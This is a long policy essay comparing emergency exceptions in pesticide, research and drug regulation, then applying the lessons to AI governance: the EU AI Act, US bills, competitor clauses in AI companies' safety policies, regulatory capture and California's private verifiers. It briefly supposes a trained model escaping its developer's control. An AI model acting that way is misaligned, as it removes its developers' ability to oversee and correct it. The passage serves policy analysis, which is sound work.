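American law forbids the sale of a pesticide for any use that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has not registered. Section 18 of the pesticide statute lets the EPA exempt a state or federal agency from this ban in an emergency, which EPA rules define as an "urgent, non-routine" situation. A state usually applies on behalf of its growers to prevent an economic loss. The ordinary exemption lasts up to a year, and in a crisis a state can allow an unregistered use for 15 days without asking the EPA first.

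In *EPA's Repeat Emergency Exemptions May Provide Potential for Abuse*, Guerrero (1991) presented the findings of Congress's audit office to a House subcommittee. The EPA had allowed more than 4,000 emergency exemptions since 1978. The yearly number rose from 149 in 1978 to 698 in 1982, mainly because invalid test data had delayed ordinary registrations, so states used emergency exemptions to get around the delays.

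The EPA was supposed to become stricter about an exemption after three years if the manufacturer had not filed a complete application for registration. In fiscal year 1990, it received 66 requests to renew exemptions that had already run for more than three years, and it denied one. At that rate, about 86% of those exemptions would have lasted another ten years if growers had reapplied every year.

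The fungicide DCNA shows how emergency exemptions can continue for years. Virginia asked to use it on peanuts in 1977, and Oklahoma followed in 1978. In 1984 the head of the EPA's pesticide office wrote that he was very unlikely to allow it again. The EPA refused Oklahoma in 1985 because growers could buy a registered alternative, then allowed DCNA in 1986 after the alternative had failed to prevent heavy losses. In 1987 it refused again, but approved a second application the same year without any new information. The agency still lacked a study of whether the chemical caused cancer in mice. By 1990 the EPA had concluded that the manufacturer was not making a good-faith effort to register DCNA, but it granted the exemption because growers would otherwise have lost money.

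Repeat exemptions also left the EPA without evidence it needed to judge them. Its analysts try to compare five years of crop data to see whether a pest would cause a serious loss, but after several treated seasons they had no recent figures from untreated fields. Manufacturers that could already sell a product under an exemption had less reason to pay for tests, while competitors that registered theirs bore the full cost.

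In 1992, a House subcommittee asked for an absolute time limit on emergency pesticide exemptions. EPA's *Pesticides; Emergency Exemption Process Revisions* (2006) instead made renewal easier by letting a state certify that the previous year's emergency still existed. According to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Petition for Rulemaking to Limit Specific Emergency Exemptions to Two Years* (2020), the EPA had proposed to allow this for at most three years but dropped the cap after growers, state agencies and manufacturers objected. The Center, an environmental group, counts 170 exemptions for the insecticide bifenthrin between 2010 and mid-2019. All of them were for "emergencies" that lasted at least three years, and 163 were for ones that lasted at least six.

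Exemptions can also undo a court's decision. In 2015 a federal appeals court struck down the registration of sulfoxaflor, an insecticide that is highly toxic to bees. The EPA registered it again for fewer crops, leaving out cotton and sorghum, but states then obtained exemptions for both crops. The Center for Biological Diversity (2018) examined 78 of these exemptions and reported that the EPA had allowed sulfoxaflor on more than 17.5 million acres.

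Most of the pests were real, and some were disastrous. Citrus greening, a bacterial disease with no known cure, cost Florida's growers an estimated $1.66 billion over five years. But a pest that returns every summer is a chronic problem, and the EPA has explained that its rules don't count chronic problems as emergencies. The agency could have told manufacturers that they would lose the market unless they registered the product.

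Nobody knows how much harm or good the exemptions did. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Measures and Management Controls Needed to Improve EPA's Pesticide Emergency Exemption Process* (2018) found that the pesticide office had no measure of how well the programme protected health or the environment, although the EPA says it must confirm that each exempted use meets the required safety standards. The office's only official measure was how many days a review took, and the public database didn't show how many acres growers had sprayed. When the inspectors recommended measuring the effects, the agency replied that this was neither appropriate nor feasible.

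### Neonicotinoids in Europe

In 2018 the European Union banned the outdoor use of three neonicotinoids, a class of insecticides that harm bees. EASAC, which brings together Europe's science academies, has noted that many member states kept using them under an emergency clause. The clause lets a country authorise an unapproved pesticide for up to 120 days when it has no other reasonable way to contain a danger.

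*Banned pesticides still in use in the EU*, by the campaign group PAN Europe, examined 24 unapproved substances and found 236 emergency authorisations for 14 of them between 2019 and 2022. Neonicotinoids accounted for 47.5% of these authorisations. In the first quantitative study of the emergency authorisation system, Carisio, Delso and Tosi (2024) concluded that Europe was in "an enduring state of agricultural emergency".

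French beet yields fell by roughly 30% in 2020, partly because aphids had spread a virus. In 2021 the EU's food safety agency reviewed 17 emergency authorisations for beet in 11 countries and judged all of them justified, because growers had no adequate alternative or because pests might become resistant to the alternatives. That finding supports the individual decisions, but it doesn't show that the danger was exceptional. Seed companies also coated the seeds before anyone knew whether the insects would come.

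Belgium issued six such authorisations in late 2018, for beet, carrots, lettuce and other crops. Two campaign groups and a beekeeper sued, and the Belgian court referred the case to the Court of Justice of the EU. In *Pesticide Action Network Europe ASBL and Others v État belge* (2023), case C-162/21, the Court distinguished a product that nobody has approved from one that the EU has expressly prohibited. The emergency clause makes an exception to the general rule that every pesticide needs authorisation, but it does not mention the separate power to ban treated seeds. Since courts read exceptions strictly, a member state may not use the clause to override such a ban.

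The Belgian court had also asked whether a danger counts if it is foreseeable, common or even cyclical. Epstein, Chapron and Verheggen had expected in *What is an emergency?* that the answers would influence how other fields of law define emergencies. The Court didn't answer those questions because its first answer settled the case. A country can therefore still try to declare the same emergency every year for an unapproved substance, provided the EU has not expressly banned the use.

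Officials from 24 member states discussed the ruling with the Commission the next month, according to the European Commission's *Informal Technical Meeting on emergency authorisations* (2023). In July, the campaigners who had won the case complained that the ruling had not been implemented (PAN Europe, *EU Court of Justice ruling C-162/21 on emergency authorisations not implemented*, 2023).

After Britain left the EU, ministers granted an emergency exception each year from 2021 to 2024 for treating beet seeds in England with a neonicotinoid. Growers could use the chemical only if a scientific forecast of virus infection passed a threshold. In 2021 the forecast was about 8% and the threshold 9%, so they couldn't use it. The forecast passed the threshold in each of the next three years. Ministers refused the application in January 2025. The threshold prevented use in a year when the danger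 was low, but it didn't stop repeated use.

### Exemptions from the pause on gain-of-function research

In *gain-of-function* research, scientists alter a virus in ways that may make it more contagious or deadly, to prepare for strains that might arise naturally. On 17 October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and bird flu in federal laboratories, the U.S. Government (2014) paused new funding for such research on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. A footnote let the head of a funding agency make an exception for research "urgently necessary to protect the public health or national security".

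The NIH stopped 21 projects, and 10 of them later got funding through exemptions, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. The pause was supposed to last less than a year but lasted 38 months. That exemption rate looks generous, though some of the exempted work had a clear purpose. BuzzFeed News' *The US Government Just Lifted A Ban On Making Deadly Viruses* describes one project that adapted MERS to infect mice so that researchers could test drugs and vaccines. The microbiologist Stanley Perlman got his exemption in January 2015, three months into the pause. MERS was killing people then and had no vaccine, so the urgency was plausible. Experiments to find out what would help bird flu infect people stayed blocked.

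No known outbreak came from the exempted projects, but there were so few of them that this is weak evidence of safety. If each of ten projects had a 1% chance of an accident, there would still be about a 90% chance of no accident in any of them. The benefits are just as hard to measure. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch thought such experiments had done almost nothing to prepare for a pandemic. He also wanted the pause to cover privately funded work, which it never did.

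When the pause ended in December 2017, a standing review replaced it. The Department of Health and Human Services lists four projects that its panel has reviewed. The panel accepted two bird-flu projects with changes and refused to fund the dangerous parts of two others. But the panel sees only what the funding agency refers to it, so if the agency interprets "dangerous" narrowly, work can proceed without an exception. In May 2025 President Trump signed an order restricting this research further (Zimmer and Anthes, 2025).

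### Emergency authorisation of drugs and vaccines

Since 2004 the FDA has been able to authorise an unapproved medical product in an emergency. The law requires evidence that the product may be effective, rather than proof that it works. It also requires evidence that the likely benefits outweigh the risks and that no adequate approved alternative is available.

The FDA's first emergency authorisation was for the military. In October 2004 a judge stopped the Pentagon's compulsory anthrax vaccinations because the FDA had not properly approved the vaccine for use against inhaled anthrax. The Pentagon cited a potential military emergency, and in January 2005 the FDA authorised the vaccine on condition that troops could refuse it. No anthrax attack came, and the authorisation lapsed a year later, after the FDA had finished its ordinary review.

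During the COVID-19 pandemic the FDA issued several hundred emergency authorisations, most of them for tests. On 28 March 2020 it authorised the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine on thin evidence and under political pressure. Larger trials then showed no benefit, and the FDA revoked the authorisation on 15 June. The evidence for the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine was much stronger when the FDA authorised it that December. A trial with about 44,000 volunteers had shown 95% protection against illness, and the main gap in the evidence was the short follow-up. The FDA gave the vaccine full approval eight months later.

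Those eight months mattered because thousands of Americans were dying every day that winter. A model published by the Commonwealth Fund, a health-research foundation, estimated that vaccination had prevented more than three million American deaths by November 2022. John Ioannidis and colleagues later estimated that it had prevented about 2.5 million deaths worldwide through 2024. The size of the benefit is therefore disputed, but even the lower estimate far exceeds the harm from hydroxychloroquine.

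Faster approval worked better than the pesticide exemptions partly because manufacturers wanted to move on to full approval. Full approval let them advertise freely and keep selling after the emergency, so they finished their trials. A pesticide company with a yearly exemption already had the sales it wanted. The FDA was also getting new results from studies comparing patients who got the product with patients who did not, while the EPA was losing the untreated fields it could use for comparison.

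Even so, emergency authorisations can outlast emergencies. The 2004 law made each emergency declaration expire after a year unless the government renewed it, but Congress removed that limit in 2013. Some authorisations for COVID-19 vaccines stayed in force until August 2025, more than two years after the public health emergency ended.

### Rivalry, war and the case for having no exceptions

The pesticide record comes from peacetime, when the pressure on officials was mostly economic. Opponents of exceptions worry more about wars and arms races. A government that believes a rival is about to gain a decisive weapon will fear the rival more than the technology. It will then invoke the exception when the technology is most dangerous and there is little time to test it, so the limit will work only when there is little need for it.

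Poison gas is a mixed precedent for such exceptions. An international declaration of 1899 banned projectiles that spread it, and when Germany attacked with chlorine in 1915, its defenders pointed out that the gas had come from cylinders, not projectiles. Many governments later accepted the 1925 Geneva Protocol against gas on condition that it would no longer bind them towards an enemy that broke it. That exception went unused on Europe's battlefields in the Second World War, largely because each side could retaliate. But Italy had used gas in Ethiopia, and Japan used it in China, against opponents that could not respond with gas. An exception for a rival's misconduct seems to stay within its limits when both sides can see a violation and both would suffer from the response.

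The German jurist Carl Schmitt thought that law could not solve this problem. "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception", he wrote in *Political Theology* (1922). No statute can list every emergency in advance, or say what each will require, so in his view the real power belongs to whoever makes that decision. He was writing under a constitution that let the German president rule by decree in an emergency. In 1932 the president issued around 60 such decrees while parliament passed five laws. (Schmitt joined the Nazi party the following year.)

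The pesticide record partly supports Schmitt, because EPA officials had a written definition of an emergency but still decided each case by looking at the particular losses involved. But Schmitt assumed that one person or body must have the last word, and a constitution can divide the decision. A Belgian minister decided that beet growers faced an emergency, and judges in Luxembourg decided that the emergency did not allow him to override the ban. Ackerman's proposal divides the decision over time by requiring a larger majority for each renewal of emergency powers.

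Defenders of emergency exceptions usually argue that people will break or repeal a rule that has no exceptions. James Madison made this argument in 1788, when critics of the proposed US Constitution wanted to forbid a peacetime army. "It is in vain to oppose constitutional barriers to the impulse of self-preservation", he wrote in *Federalist* No. 41. He argued that a country could hardly promise to stay unprepared for war unless it could hold its enemies to the same promise. He added that a breach forced by necessity does lasting damage because it sets a precedent for unnecessary ones.

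Madison's argument is strong when a rival can impose its will on a country that holds back. It is weaker for a technology that could harm its maker. If a model is likely to escape its developer's control, training it before the rival does only makes the accident happen sooner. The argument also supports a narrow exception better than a broad one, because officials who can get a two-week exemption have less reason to break the law.

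In *Chaos and Rules* (2003), the legal scholar Oren Gross proposed leaving emergency exceptions out of the law. Under his proposal, officials may break the law when they believe public safety requires it, but they must do so openly and then accept the public's verdict. Legislators or jurors can excuse the act, or the official can lose office, pay damages or go to prison. The statute keeps its full force for the next case, and the risk of punishment discourages weak claims of emergency. Abraham Lincoln did something similar in 1861, when he enlarged the army without authority and then sought and received Congress's approval.

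Critics reply that frightened people will excuse almost anything, and that officials who break the law prefer to do it in secret. Gross's idea also depends on harm being repairable afterwards. It might suit an official who shuts down a dangerous model without clear legal authority, because a court can let the model back online and order the government to pay. When a company publishes dangerous model weights, the idea works very badly, because the public could condemn the release but could not recall the weights or collect damages larger than the company's assets.

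### The EU AI Act

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether the user is an army or a contractor. The exclusion needs no official approval, never expires, and does not require anyone to publish a reason for relying on it.

The word "exclusively" is the main limit on the exemption. If a company sells the same system to an army and to hospitals, the Act covers it, and a military system comes under the Act once the police or a relief agency use it for other purposes. The paragraph also exempts only AI systems, not the general-purpose models inside them, so a developer can't escape the duties for models with systemic risk just by selling to a defence ministry as well. The Act probably wouldn't cover a model trained only for a defence ministry, even though the makers of such models are the most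 likely to want them to help with weapons and cyberattacks.

High-risk systems, such as those used in policing or recruitment, normally have to pass a *conformity assessment* before anyone may sell or use them. Article 46 lets a national authority allow the sale or use of a particular system before the assessment is complete, for "exceptional reasons" such as public security or the protection of life and health. The permission is temporary, and the assessment must continue without undue delay.

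This exception has better safeguards than the EU's pesticide clause. The authority must first conclude that the system meets the Act's substantive requirements, so the exception mainly changes the order of the paperwork. It must also inform the Commission and the other member states, which have 15 days to object. If the Commission finds the permission unjustified, the authority must withdraw it. In urgent cases the police may start using a system before asking for permission. If the authority refuses, they must stop at once and discard the results, though this can't undo an arrest. The duties that Article 46 relaxes don't apply yet, so nobody knows how often authorities will use the exception.

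Article 46 does not cover general-purpose models, because developers don't need permission to release them. If the EU introduced a licence for frontier models, it would have to decide whether to write a similar exception.

### Defence in the American bills

In the FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, the definition of catastrophic risk excludes any risk from "lawful activity of the Federal Government." California's SB 53 has the same exclusion. If the Pentagon lawfully used a commercial model to attack foreign computer networks, the commerce secretary could not base an emergency order on the risk that the model might spread to civilian hospitals. The developer would still have to assess the dangers of its own training, internal use and commercial sales.

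The exclusion is narrower than Europe's because it applies to activities rather than products. Its weak point is the word "lawful", because to act against a reckless military use, the secretary would have to accuse another department of breaking the law. The president can dismiss the heads of both departments.

Sanders and Casar go much further. Their summary says that "no person or entity" may develop or deploy superintelligent AI, and it mentions no exception for defence. This wording may not bind the government, however. American courts presume that "person" in a statute does not include the federal government unless Congress shows otherwise, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Return Mail v. Postal Service* (2019). "Entity" is broader, but whether it covers the government is arguable. The sponsors compare their proposed prison terms with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons,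 and nuclear law lets the American government build its own. If Congress wants the ban to cover the Pentagon and its contractors, it should name them.

Naming them would raise Madison's objection most strongly, since a president who thought China was close to superintelligence would press Congress for an exception or ignore the ban. The sponsors respond by seeking a worldwide ban through treaties and export controls. Until such an agreement exists, an explicit defence exception with an outside check might restrict the government more than a ban it could quietly interpret as exempting itself.

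### Competitor clauses in companies' safety policies

AI companies have written exceptions into their own policies. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic would first have consulted governments and, as far as possible, made its case publicly. The second version, from October 2024, allowed an exception in less extreme circumstances. If another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might reduce its own, on the grounds that it would then be adding little to the total risk. It promised that it would then acknowledge the danger and press the US government for regulation.

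Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped the promise to pause whenever safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic would no longer hold back if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. In 29 months, an exception for an extreme emergency became part of the ordinary policy. The company's reason is worth considering, because a careful developer that stops alone may let careless ones take the lead. But companies in this industry usually compete closely, so a pledge that applies only to a clear leader will seldom apply.

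OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, attaches more conditions to its clause about competitors. If another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer".

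That last condition prevents a full race to the bottom, but it still lets OpenAI weaken its safeguards considerably. Suppose OpenAI blocks 99% of dangerous requests and a rival blocks 90%. OpenAI could drop to 91% and still be the stricter of the two, but nine times as many dangerous requests would get through. The condition about overall risk ought to prevent this, but OpenAI itself decides whether that condition is met.

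Competitor clauses can also let one company's mistake lead others to cut their safeguards. If five developers have such clauses, and each has a 10% chance in a given year of wrongly concluding that a rival has cut its safeguards, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 41%, as in the example of the unilateralist's curse. Once that company cuts its own safeguards, each of the other four can correctly say that it adds little to a danger that others have already created. A legal minimum would stop this, because no company could go below it, whatever the others did.

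### What kept exceptions narrow

The pesticide exceptions all had a time limit, which did little by itself.

| Exception | Longest single grant | Limit on repeats | Who decides | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US pesticides | Usually one year | None | EPA, at a state's request | Many "emergencies" lasted six years or more |
| EU neonicotinoids | 120 days | None, until the 2023 ruling barred overriding an express ban | The member state itself | About 112 authorisations in four years |
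| English beet seeds | One season | None, but each use depended on a forecast | Ministers | Unused in 2021, used for three years, then refused |
| Gain-of-function research | Not specified | Not specified | Head of the funding agency | 10 of 21 projects exempted |
| Hydroxychloroquine | Until revoked | Not needed | FDA | Revoked after 11 weeks |

An expiry date limits an exemption only if renewal is difficult. The EPA's exemptions expired every year, but a state could renew them with a short certificate. A cap on renewals would have forced manufacturers to register their products. In its petition, the Center for Biological Diversity asks for a maximum of two years in any ten, and notes that the EPA usually decides on a new use for a registered pesticide within two years.

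France's Constitutional Council has treated narrow, temporary exemptions differently from broad, open-ended ones. In December 2020 it upheld a law that let beet growers use banned neonicotinoids, because the exemption covered one crop and ended in July 2023. In August 2025 it struck down a new exemption, partly because it covered every crop and had no fixed end date.

Requiring outside approval for an emergency exception helps when the approver does not benefit from the exception. European farm ministries approved emergency pesticide use for their own growers. In 2020, after an earlier review by the EU's food safety agency had found some of these authorisations unjustified, the Commission forbade Lithuania and Romania to repeat them. In the United States, the head of the NIH decided on exemptions for virus research that the NIH itself wanted to fund.

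Published reasons are most useful when they include results. The FDA could revoke hydroxychloroquine's emergency authorization in June 2020 because trials had measured the drug's effects. The EPA's public database listed the chemical and the crop but not the acreage or the effects. Defence agencies can't publish everything, but they could show their reasons and test results to a judge or a congressional committee with security clearance.

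Suppose a new disease is spreading, and an unlicensed AI model is unusually good at designing treatments. Under an emergency exception to the licensing requirement, the licensing authority could allow hospitals and laboratories to use the model for 30 days. It would have to publish its reasons within a week and could renew the permission once, with a judge's consent. The developer would have to report what the model had done and apply for a full licence on the first day. If the application failed, access would end.

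An emergency exception should never allow the developer to publish the model's weights, because the weights would remain available after the exception expired. If foreign researchers need the model, the developer can let them use it over the internet.

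## How licensing authorities come to serve the companies they license

The EPA renewed the exemption for DCNA to spare peanut growers a loss. Officials who deal with the same businesses every week can come to think those businesses' losses matter most. This is called *regulatory capture* when the industry works to bring it about and the public is worse off. A licensing authority is especially valuable to capture because it can let one company into a market and keep its rivals out.

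### What counts as capture

The best-known theory of capture comes from the Chicago economist George Stigler. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), he argued that industries usually acquire their own regulation, and that it is "designed and operated primarily for" the industry's benefit. He reasoned that a rule keeping out new firms is worth more to an influential industry than a cash subsidy, because new firms would enter to share the cash. If five firms split a subsidy of $1 billion a year, each gets $200 million, but if twenty more arrive, each gets $40 million.

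Stigler tested his theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Trucks competed with railways mainly over short distances, so he expected, and found, stricter limits in states where the average rail journey was short. The length of rail journeys, the number of trucks on farms and the quality of the roads together explained about half the variation in the limits on four-wheel trucks. Concern for the road surface can't explain why Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railway.

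Stigler's followers often inferred a rule's purpose from who gained by it. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object that almost every rule benefits somebody, so a search for winners almost always succeeds. They want anyone who alleges capture to say what policy would serve the public, and to show that the actual policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest and that the industry deliberately caused a good part of the shift. They admit that this test will miss some real cases, but think false diagnoses are the more common mistake.

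In 1892, the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the new Interstate Commerce Commission, because the railways could make use of it. Carpenter and Moss point out that his letter, which scholars have quoted for decades as proof of regulatory capture, contains only a prediction by an interested party.

Large firms can have a consistent advantage even when the regulator is honest. In 2004, Carpenter used a mathematical model to show that such a regulator may approve established companies' products faster because it already knows more about those companies.

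Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture, where a regulation still does more good than harm, from strong capture, where the public would be better off without it or with a complete replacement. Suppose a licence requirement would be worth $5 billion a year to the public if officials ran it well. If industry pressure cuts that to $2 billion, the capture is weak and the agency needs reform. If it turns the benefit into a $1 billion loss, the capture is strong. Critics of regulation often recommend abolition based on evidence of weak capture.

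### Information and staff

A licensing authority can come to depend on an industry without anyone acting corruptly. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that this risk is greatest where technology changes fast, companies know much more than officials, and a few firms hold most of the resources, as in AI. Officials who recognise that they lack knowledge ask the leading companies for advice. If an authority asked how many weeks a proper test takes, only a few developers could answer from experience, and all of them would prefer the test to be short.

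Officials may also hope to work for those companies later. In 2018, Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann published a study of American patent examiners, many of whom leave to join firms that file patent applications. They reported that examiners granted significantly more patents to the firms that later hired them, and that the effect was strongest in years when those firms were hiring. The extra patents also tended to be of lower quality, judged by how often later patents cited them, and the overall pattern is hard to explain by expertise alone.

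Ed deHaan and colleagues, by contrast, studied 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) who worked on 284 accounting cases between 1990 and 2007. Those who later joined private law firms had generally enforced the law more aggressively, probably because a tough record advertised their skill, though there were some signs of leniency among lawyers based in Washington. Whether the hope of a new job makes officials lenient therefore depends on what the employer wants, since patent firms gain from every patent granted, while law firms want people who know how prosecutors win cases.

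Examiners at an AI licensing authority would probably have good reason to become competent, because developers would want to hire former officials who could predict which tests a model had to pass. But there are only a handful of frontier developers, so an examiner who refused one of them a license would lose a large share of possible employers.

### Fees and the speed of drug approval

Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees towards the FDA's reviews, and the agency has accepted deadlines in return. The fees now cover about two-thirds of the cost of its work on human drugs. This makes the FDA a good test of whether companies can capture an agency just by funding it.

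Congress's audit office reported that the median approval time for a standard new drug fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. The share of new drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons hardly changed, at 3.1% in the eight years before the fees and 3.5% in the eight years after. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that the faster approvals had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. They put the loss from drugs that turned out to be unsafe at no more than 56,000 years, so the public seems to have gained along with the industry.

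The deadlines may have done some harm. In 2008 Carpenter and two colleagues reported that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely than others to be withdrawn later for safety reasons. There were few withdrawals, so the estimate was imprecise, and FDA staff disputed some of the data. In another study, Carpenter found that reviews had sped up because the agency had more staff, and that it made little difference whether fees or taxes paid for the staff.

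A drug company owes the application fee whether or not the FDA approves the drug, and it can't take its application to a more lenient agency. Most of the fee money now comes from annual charges on approved drugs, but a formula in the law fixes the total in advance, so approving one more drug doesn't enlarge the agency's budget. These features probably matter more than the source of the money. The greater risk is that the FDA renegotiates its deadlines with the industry every five years, when the law authorising the fees comes up for renewal.

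### Delegated inspection and the Boeing 737 MAX

When Boeing developed the 737 MAX, about 1,500 of its employees checked designs on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and an FAA office of roughly 45 people oversaw them. According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, the FAA at first delegated 28 of the project's 87 certification plans to Boeing, and by late 2016 it had delegated 79.

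The aircraft had new software, called MCAS, that pushed the nose down when a single sensor indicated that the nose was too high. During development, Boeing increased how far the software could move part of the tail at a time from 0.6 degrees to 2.5. Key FAA engineers learned of this change only after the first crash. Faulty sensor readings set off the software on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

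A House committee later published an internal Boeing survey from 2016, in which 39% of respondents who worked on the FAA's behalf reported potential undue pressure. The committee also found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour. Boeing had lobbied for more delegation, which Congress expanded in October 2018, weeks before the first crash.

By Carpenter and Moss's test, this is good evidence of capture in how the FAA supervised Boeing, but weaker evidence that capture caused the crashes. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. That deception doesn't necessarily mean the agency was captured, although an agency that does so little of the work itself is easier to deceive.

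The longer record of delegation doesn't fit the theory well. American airlines flew from February 2009 to January 2025 without a major fatal crash, while manufacturers' employees did much of the checking. But Boeing's engineers, unlike AI developers, could calculate how often parts would fail. A manufacturer also loses customers when its aircraft crash, whereas the victims of a model's misuse may never have been its developer's customers. Delegating tests to AI developers would therefore be riskier than delegating them was in aviation.

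### Rules that keep rivals out

Licensing can reduce competition. In a 2019 study, Peter Blair and Bobby Chung compared neighbouring counties on either side of state borders where one state licensed an occupation and the other did not. They found that licensing reduced the number of people working in the occupation by 17–27% on average. The result shows that licensing is a barrier to entry, but not who wanted the barrier or whether it improved service for customers.

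The Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly between American cities, and no new major airline started under it between 1938 and the publication of Stigler's article. In the late 1970s the board's chairman, the economist Alfred Kahn, opened the market over the objections of most airlines, and Congress then abolished the board. This is harder for Stigler to explain, because airlines that controlled their regulator should have been able to keep it.

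Regulation can also favour small firms over large ones, as Stigler's figures show. When the government limited oil imports in 1959, it gave the smallest refineries quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they used, compared with 3.8% for the largest. Stigler attributed this to small firms having more influence in politics than in the market.

The costs of regulation can favor large companies over small ones. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) reports Sam Peltzman's observation that large drug companies can bear the expense of FDA trials much better than small ones, and that many small banks closed after the 2010 financial reforms. He accepts that such rules may still do more good than harm.

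### AI companies and the rules of 2026

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and Deshpande, 2024), an early study of regulatory capture in AI, reports interviews with 17 policy experts. Fifteen said companies influenced policy by setting its agenda, 13 mentioned direct advocacy, and 10 mentioned influence over academic research. The experts worried mainly that capture would produce weak rules or none, rather than rules that shut out competitors. The interviews record what informed people believed in 2024, when the United States had little law on frontier models for companies to capture.

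Companies have since spent heavily on both sides. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state rules, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour safeguards. Ordinary lobbying costs less. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each spent about $3 million on lobbying in Washington, and Meta spent about $26 million.

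The industry appears to be spending on competing policies. Anthropic is a major funder of the side that wants stricter rules, so neither side simply represents the public. Anthropic might gain from rules that its rivals find more expensive to follow. That possible motive is a reason to examine its proposals closely, but it proves no more than Olney's letter did.

The clearest dispute over a particular rule concerned Executive Order 14409. The draft that Trump was due to sign on 21 May 2026 would have given the government up to 90 days with a powerful model before other trusted partners got it. Trump called off the signing hours beforehand. According to Semafor's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg derail Trump AI order*, Musk, Zuckerberg and David Sacks had persuaded the White House to drop the draft, which OpenAI supported. Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?* reported that Musk denied this,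 saying he had spoken to the president only after Trump declined to sign, and that Meta said much the same about Zuckerberg.

Some companies wanted a 14-day window, according to The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls*. The order Trump signed on 2 June allowed 30 days. A source told Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) that Sacks had secured the shorter period.

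The lobbying firm BGR (2026) found only one other notable difference between the drafts, a larger role for the commerce secretary. Sean Cooksey, a managing director there, thought Sacks had won a delay but "lost the war", because the government still decides which models the framework covers.

The reports are good evidence that industry figures sought a shorter window and got one, though much of the story comes from unnamed sources. Proving capture would also require showing that a 30-day window serves the public worse than a 90-day one. That is plausible, since testers need time to find dangerous abilities, but the government has published no estimate of how long they need. The companies could also have refused to take part under either version.

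### Private verifiers in California

Having private experts check developers' models is one way to reduce an authority's dependence on those developers. On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which regulate such experts. Gizmodo's *Newsom Signs AI Industry-Approved AI Regulation Bills Into Law in California* reported that Anthropic had endorsed both bills and that OpenAI had announced its support hours before the signing.

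| | SB 813: independent verification organisations | AB 1405: AI auditors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What they assess | The risks of a model or system | Whether a company has the controls that state law requires |
| When the rules apply | The state must publish its criteria by January 2028 | Auditors must register from January 2029 |
| Must a developer hire one? | No | Only if another law requires an audit |
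| Who pays | The developer, at market rates | The developer |
| Who can remove the verifier or auditor | The state's Government Operations Agency | The same agency, after a warning and a chance to fix the problem |

Under the text of SB 813 in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a verifier may not accept payment terms that depend on the result of the assessment. When the agency writes procedures for suspending or removing verifiers, it must consider conflicts of interest, false statements, poor security and conduct that casts doubt on their competence. AB 1405 treats accountants differently, since the agency refers complaints about them to the state accountancy board.

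The ban on payment by results is necessary but doesn't remove the conflict of interest, because the developer still chooses the verifier. Suppose a verifier earns $4 million a year from each of five developers. If it fails one of them, it may lose that developer's $4 million. If it passes a dangerous model, it loses the whole $20 million, but only if the agency finds out and removes the verifier. A verifier that expects a failed developer to leave therefore makes more money by passing the model, unless the chance of getting caught is above 20%. Neither law requires the agency to repeat a sample of the checks, so the real chance may be much lower.

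Bond ratings show that this worry is realistic. In 1970, the rating agency Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds, while Standard & Poor's charged investors until 1974. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Standard & Poor's had been stricter, but the difference disappeared once it started charging issuers too.

The companies' support for the California bills doesn't prove capture, and the drafting history contains evidence for and against it. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an early version would have made courts presume that a developer had taken reasonable care if a private body had certified its model. That presumption would have greatly helped developers facing lawsuits, but legislators removed it. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in court but doesn't settle the case.

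CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that earlier drafts of the bill barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final law only forbids them to seek or accept such a job while they are working on the audit, so an auditor could start negotiating for one as soon as the audit ends. The law does stop people who recently worked on a system at a company from joining the team that audits it.

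Because SB 813 is voluntary, a developer that dislikes a verifier's standards can do without a verifier. The federal FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire one, which would give verifiers more power and make it more important to stop developers from choosing lenient ones.

### Would a licence entrench the largest developers?

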